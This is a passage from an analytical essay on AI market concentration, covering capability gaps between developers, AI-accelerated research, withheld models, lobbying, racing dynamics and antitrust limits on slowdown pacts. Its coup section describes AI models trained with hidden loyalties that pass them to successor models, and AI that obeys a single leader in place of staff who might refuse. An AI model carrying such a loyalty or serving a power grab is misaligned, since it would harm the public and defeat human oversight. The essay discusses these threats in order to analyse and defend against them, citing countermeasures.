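| n = 1.2, after 2 years | 3.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| n = 1.2, after 4 years | 12.9 | 43.3 | 3.4 |

The absolute gap grows in both cases, from 1 to 3.5 when n is 0.8 and from 1 to about 30 when n is 1.2. When n is 1.2, the equation gives the leader infinite capability in under nine years, so it can only describe a limited period.

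The gap in time, however, stays constant. The follower reaches each level about 18 months after the leader if n is 0.8, or 16 months after if n is 1.2. Comparisons of AI developers usually report this delay, but a steady delay of a few months is consistent with a proportional lead that is either shrinking or exploding.

### Copying, staff and limited compute

The equation leaves out what followers learn from leaders, for example through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In the example with n at 1.2, the leader at first grows 57% a year and the follower 50%. If copying also closed about 7.5% of the gap each year, the follower would keep pace. But copying would have to get faster to hold the ratio steady, closing 15% of the gap a year once the two had reached 64 and 32.

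Ideas also spread when employees change companies and when researchers publish papers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Google researchers developed and published the transformer, the design used in today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models. A leading company can publish less, as the largest developers now do, but it is harder to stop employees from leaving with what they know.

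Research also needs compute for experiments, and faster AI does not supply more of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Suppose a research project used to take ten weeks, six for writing code and four for running experiments. Writing the code eight times as fast would cut the project to 4.75 weeks, making it about twice as fast overall. Even if writing the code took no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast.

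Limited compute therefore slows the feedback but also changes who benefits. If every developer had excellent AI researchers, those with the most servers for experiments would make the most progress. Google could then gain more by taking servers back from its cloud customers than by renting them out.

### Whether AI was speeding up AI research in late 2026

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

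The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

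Both accounts may be accurate. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so faster releases do not necessarily mean that the best model improved faster. AI's help may also have offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, in which case progress would have slowed without it. Where the accounts conflict, a measured index is better evidence than an executive's remark about products on sale.

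The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. Largely on that evidence, all its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. The speed-up is an outside group's estimate for a single lab. That estimate and DeepMind's finding could both be right, in which case that lab would be pulling away from the others.

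Nobody has measured n, but DeepMind's steady index suggests it was probably below 1, if each point on the index stands for the same percentage gain in A. In that case, progress was steady even though the lab's compute was presumably growing, which raises k and should have made progress accelerate. But n could rise quickly once AI can do whole research projects, because people would no longer limit the pace.

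### The gap between leaders and followers

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was 177 days behind.

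Other measures show similar delays. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on small hacking tasks and found that two Chinese open-weight models matched closed ones released four or five months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the delay was 6 to 10 months.

Because Moonshot is Chinese, the 93 days are also a rough estimate of how far China is behind the United States, unless a Chinese developer has a better closed model. The gap had looked larger in April, when the US government's testing center put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A 3% gap on Epoch AI's scale would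 represent five or six months of progress, since GPT-5.5 scores only 26% higher than GPT-4, which came out three years before it.

Chinese developers have come this close with far less compute and revenue. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. If capability were proportional to compute or revenue, Chinese developers would be much further behind.

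The average hides large differences between skills. A joint British and American government test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyber tasks, including writing programs that exploit security flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on other models' answers, as a possible reason. If Moonshot did this, it would help explain the weakness, because American developers restrict answers about hacking and leave little to copy.

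The choice of tests also affects how large the gap between models appears. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the period when it was designed. An old test that every model passes will show no gap, even if only two developers' models can complete a week-long programming project.

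### Models that developers keep back

All these delays are measured between models that the public can use. A developer might finish a model in January, use it internally until May and then release it. If a follower matches it in August and releases its own model at once, the public delay is three months but the real one is seven. The leader would also have had four months of help from a model that nobody else could buy. If that help made its research 25% faster, it would have done five months of work in those four months.

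A leader that withholds its model also prevents distillation, because rivals can't train on the model's answers. In the equation, this reduces the copying that might otherwise offset an n above 1.

Some unreleased models are clearly powerful. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the methods.

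Developers can also limit a model to selected customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use Mythos. This keeps criminals from getting dangerous help and lets defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. It also means Anthropic decides which organizations get the full capability.

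A developer that depends on sales loses revenue if it withholds a model. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025 and half to serve customers. It could double its research compute by closing ChatGPT and its other services, but it would lose its revenue and probably its investors' support. Google could keep a model internal for longer and pay for the compute with search advertising revenue. An incumbent's profits may therefore be more useful for withholding a model than for building it, although Google has so far chosen to release models quickly.

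### Who else could have paid for it

A dominant position in search or cloud computing did not decide who built the best AI. Google had more money than any start-up and had developed the transformer, but Korinek and Vipra write that the rapid rise of language models caught both of its AI teams by surprise. OpenAI took the lead first, and by late 2026 Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model.

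Existing market power did determine who supplied OpenAI and Anthropic with money and servers. Microsoft alone had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by November 2024. Whether the two companies could have managed without such partners depends on which date one considers.

When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI had almost nothing to sell. Even in 2023 the whole market for generative AI was worth only about $3 billion. But a cloud company, unlike a pension fund, could also profit from renting servers to the developer. Suppose a $10 billion stake has an 8% chance of being worth $100 billion and will otherwise be worthless. Its expected value is $8 billion, so an ordinary investor would refuse. A cloud company that also expects $3 billion of profit from server rental would accept, because its total expected return is $11 billion.

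By 2026 investors other than the incumbents were willing to finance AI. xAI raised enough to own most of the compute it used, lenders were financing data centers for CoreWeave and Oracle, and Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. Without the incumbents' money, financing on this scale would probably have arrived a few years later, after developers had shown with smaller models that customers would pay.

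Governments did not offer a comparable alternative. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, reports that the US Department of Energy planned nine supercomputers with technology companies, and that the largest AI system at its laboratories was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips. Even if each chip equaled three H100s, that system would have about a sixth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. AI investment worldwide was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US output and roughly what the country spends on defense. A government might spend that much if it believed its security depended on AI, but it would probably fund one national project, which would leave AI development more concentrated than it is now.

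The fixed cost of training limits the number of leading developers, whether the money comes from Microsoft, bondholders or taxpayers. The incumbents' profits most likely made the race happen sooner and gave cloud companies a large part in it, but they had much less to do with why so few developers lead. Followers are three or four months behind, and there is little sign so far that any one developer can keep the others out.

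## How an AI lead could become political power, and whether competition reduces the danger

Even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if its holder used it to escape outside control. Wealth alone is not enough to do that. Nvidia is enormously profitable, yet the US government still decides whether it may sell its best chips to China. Centralized capability is dangerous, and not just unequal, when no court, government, rival or workforce can stop the organization that has it. Korinek and Vipra expect that if AI could do any mental work, market concentration would give the AI's owners power far beyond the economy, so they see competition policy as a check on that power as well as on prices.

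### How market power buys political influence

*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", in which a firm uses money to gain political influence and then uses that influence to make more money. The name comes from the family of bankers who came to rule Florence. Market power makes this easier. Suppose a new law would add $1 billion a year to an industry's profits, and lobbying for it costs $20 million. A firm with 90% of the market would gain $900 million a year, so it would pay for the lobbying itself. If a hundred equal firms shared the market, none would pay alone, because each would gain only $10 million a year.

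Zingales adds that a dominant firm can influence officials without spending anything, because they expect it to be around to offer them jobs later. It also needs influence more, since a government could tax or regulate away its large profits.

England's East India Company received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600. It kept part of that monopoly until 1833 by lending to the Treasury, lobbying and paying bribes. In a modern case, Citicorp merged with the insurer Travelers in 1998, although US law forbade banks to own insurers. The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, worked to change the law. He left office in July 1999 and joined the merged company that October for $15 million a year.

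Statistical evidence is weaker. Zingales cites a finding that regulators were 44.7% less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied, but those banks may also have been better run. Companies also spend surprisingly little on lobbying. Google spent $16 million in 2014, or 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales suggests that the most powerful companies rarely need to pay. This is hard to test, because both low and high spending would then count as evidence of influence. He therefore recommends looking at what companies obtain.

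AI companies' lobbying is also small compared with their revenue. Meta disclosed about $26 million of federal lobbying in 2025, around 0.013% of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed about $3 million. Election spending is larger. According to press reports, the group Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation. Much of it came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. In early 2026 Meta set aside $65 million for state elections, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

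Large technology companies have had mixed results in shaping AI policy so far. Several of them wanted a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. AI companies are therefore still far from being able to turn market power into political power that protects it, partly because rival companies pay for opposing campaigns. If one developer absorbed the others, that opposition would lose its funding.

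### Using AI in place of a coup's participants

Anyone who seizes power needs many people to obey. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow included the defense minister and the head of the secret police, but their forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse.

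They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone at an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that armies and ministries later adopt, and the model might pass the loyalty on to successors it helps build. Or a small group could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

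The danger from sole use depends directly on market concentration, because a rival with a similar model could detect the attack or help defend against it. A hidden loyalty is most dangerous when the security services all use one developer's models. An army that bought systems from three developers could still use two of them against a compromised third. But an army might choose a single supplier even in a competitive market.

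A head of state who wants obedient AI does not need a concentrated market, because if one developer refuses to supply it, another may agree. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use of its models, according to press reports. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI said contained similar limits. Anthropic challenged the supply-chain decision in court. Competition made Anthropic easier to replace, and a company that is easier to replace has less power to restrain a government or dictate to it.

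A coup of this kind also needs control of physical force, and in 2026 AI cannot replace most soldiers or police. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to refuse illegal orders, searching models for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. The first two measures could work even with only one developer, if outsiders could inspect its models.

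### When governments and firms stop needing people

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, that money would have to come from the owners of AI and data centers, and a strike by ordinary workers would have little effect. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to governments that depend on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens.

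Work is an unusually equal source of bargaining power. Growiec and colleagues point out that everyone has exactly one brain, whereas people can accumulate and inherit capital without limit. They also mention that AI itself, rather than any group of owners, could end up administering the gains.

Most of this process does not require market concentration, and competition may speed it up. Once AI does a task more cheaply, a firm that keeps paying people to do it will lose customers to firms that use AI. Concentration matters more once AI owners have replaced workers as the main taxpayers. If three companies each paid taxes covering a quarter of the government's budget, any of them could bargain with the government by threatening to leave, which none could do if thousands of companies each paid a little.

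The argument may underestimate the power of voting. Retired people do little paid work, yet elected governments protect their pensions. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, though its democratic institutions were already strong. But retirees have working relatives, and taxpayers expect to retire too, so retirees' influence may not carry over to a society where hardly anyone works. Labor's share of income has fallen, but nobody has shown that AI has made a government less responsive to its citizens.

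### How extra competitors can reduce caution

More competitors make it harder for one organization to dominate, but they may also make a serious accident more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models this risk as a race between n teams to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

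A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e, called enmity in the paper, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is x × s × e/μ. The cost is that its own AI becomes less safe, which matters only if it wins, so this cost is x/n. The two are equal, and no team wants to change its choice, when

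s = μ/(n × e)

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The table gives the chance of disaster, 1 − s, when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% |

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's margin over the second team. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to that margin divided by e. With e at 0.5, a margin of 0.5 allows complete safety, but a margin of 0.1 allows only 20%. A close race is therefore especially dangerous, and learning about rivals' capabilities can make teams less careful.

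Extra teams do not always increase the risk. Adding a third team to a race between two makes disaster slightly less likely if each team knows only its own capability, μ is 1, and enmity is below about 0.14. The best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two, so it can be more cautious.

The model leaves out regulators, and it assumes that only one team can win and that safety precautions always slow a team down. A rule that forced every team to meet a minimum level of safety would remove much of the danger from extra competitors. Reducing enmity would also help, since halving enmity (e) in the formula has the same effect as halving the number of teams. Teams will be less troubled by losing if courts and laws limit what a winner can do to them.

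Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of a commercial race to the bottom but hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives recruitment as an example. When new employees say they joined because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. This competitive pressure works best for practices that staff and customers can see. A developer gains much less from preventing harm to strangers who would never have known about the risk.

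### Fewer developers to supervise

A regulator with 60 qualified inspectors could place 20 at each of three developers but only six at each of ten. More developers also mean more chances of failure. If each has a 2% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model or having it stolen, and these failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 6% with three developers and 18% with ten.

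A single developer would be harder to regulate than a few rivals, however, because a regulator would have nothing to compare it with and might depend on it for expertise. Rivals can find each other's mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the problems they found. If there were three developers, a regulator could also shut one down without depriving the country of advanced AI, so its threat to do that would be more believable.

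### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Companies that want to be more careful may each be afraid to slow down first. Suppose a developer would lose $12 billion by slowing down alone, because its customers would leave, but only $2 billion if its rivals slowed down too. If it values the extra safety at $5 billion, it will slow down only as part of an agreement.

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer, even for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court replied that such arguments should be made to Congress. There are good reasons to distrust such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies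 settled.

Amodei proposed in his September essay that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. The four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

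Six days later, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but say that a joint slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs will have to prove an actual agreement, since companies can make similar announcements without one.

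The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Law360 reported the administration's reply under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and less antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

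David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already argued that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). This is true of a company acting alone. Anthropic, for instance, delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. A much longer delay would expose it to the larger loss in the example.

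### The charge of regulatory capture

A law could slow every developer without a private agreement among them. In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei outlined one with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to control the pace of the most advanced development. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. VandeHei and Allen report that on the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

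Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large developers can afford and small ones can't. Flat copyright fees put small developers at the same disadvantage.

The strength of this objection depends on whom a law would cover. California's 2025 AI safety law reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Congress could do the same. The 90-day waiting period would do little to protect a leader if its followers were exempt, since a follower three months behind could almost catch up during the wait. If the rule applied equally to everyone, it could help the leader keep its place. VandeHei and Allen point out that exempting small models is also a problem, because users can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

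Some critics want regulation but distrust the company proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was already winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for outside evaluators, are effective only because the government can punish banks.

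US law generally lets competitors lobby together for a rule they could not lawfully agree on in private. A dominant firm that wants protection from competition and a firm that is worried about safety would therefore both lobby Congress, and the same law might benefit each of them. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to examine the plan's details closely, but it does not make the plan wrong. As of early December, Congress had passed no such law. The companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29.

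### One firm, a few firms or one state

| Who controls the strongest AI | Who could still stop them | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | Its government, suppliers and staff | The government comes to depend on the firm's AI |
| A few firms | The same, and one another | They collude, or cut safety to stay ahead |
| One state | Its courts, voters and officials, and other states | AI replaces the officials and soldiers who might refuse |

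A government is the strongest check on a single firm. Data centers are large, fixed in place and need enormous amounts of electricity, so police could close one in a day. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped even Ant Group, a financial company that was among the country's most powerful businesses, from selling shares two days before trading was due to start. But a government has to know that something is wrong before it can step in. If a developer keeps its best model internal, officials may learn what the model can do only from evaluators or employees.

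Employees can warn outsiders or refuse to work. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). But staff don't always side with oversight. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he did within days. The threat to leave weakens as AI does more of the employees' work.

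Suppliers could also check a developer's power by cutting off its supply of chips, but this would work more slowly. The few makers of lithography machines, chips and memory are in different countries, so no developer controls them all. If a company with 20% of the world's compute could buy no more chips while the world total tripled in a year, its share would fall to about 7%. But the chips it already owned would keep working, so a cutoff would do little to stop a group that could seize power within months.

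Several firms of similar strength can check one another, which is the main security benefit of competition. But if the race model is right, they will also be less careful unless someone enforces a common minimum safety standard. Someone outside the group has to set that standard, because firms that cooperate closely enough to agree on safety could also agree to protect their joint position.

Competition among firms restrains a state much less than it restrains the firms themselves. A government that could lawfully order one developer to serve its leader could give ten the same order. Zingales wants a balance in which the state is strong enough to resist companies but not so strong that it can take whatever it likes from them. Merging all developers into a national project would upset that balance by ending the firms' independence and putting the strongest AI under the people who already command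 the army.

Other states would remain as a check, but they could also start their own race. If the United States and China each regarded the other's victory as almost as bad as a disaster, enmity would be close to 1. No higher authority could impose a minimum level of safety on both countries, so they would have to agree on one. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help each side learn of accidents but would not limit what either one builds.
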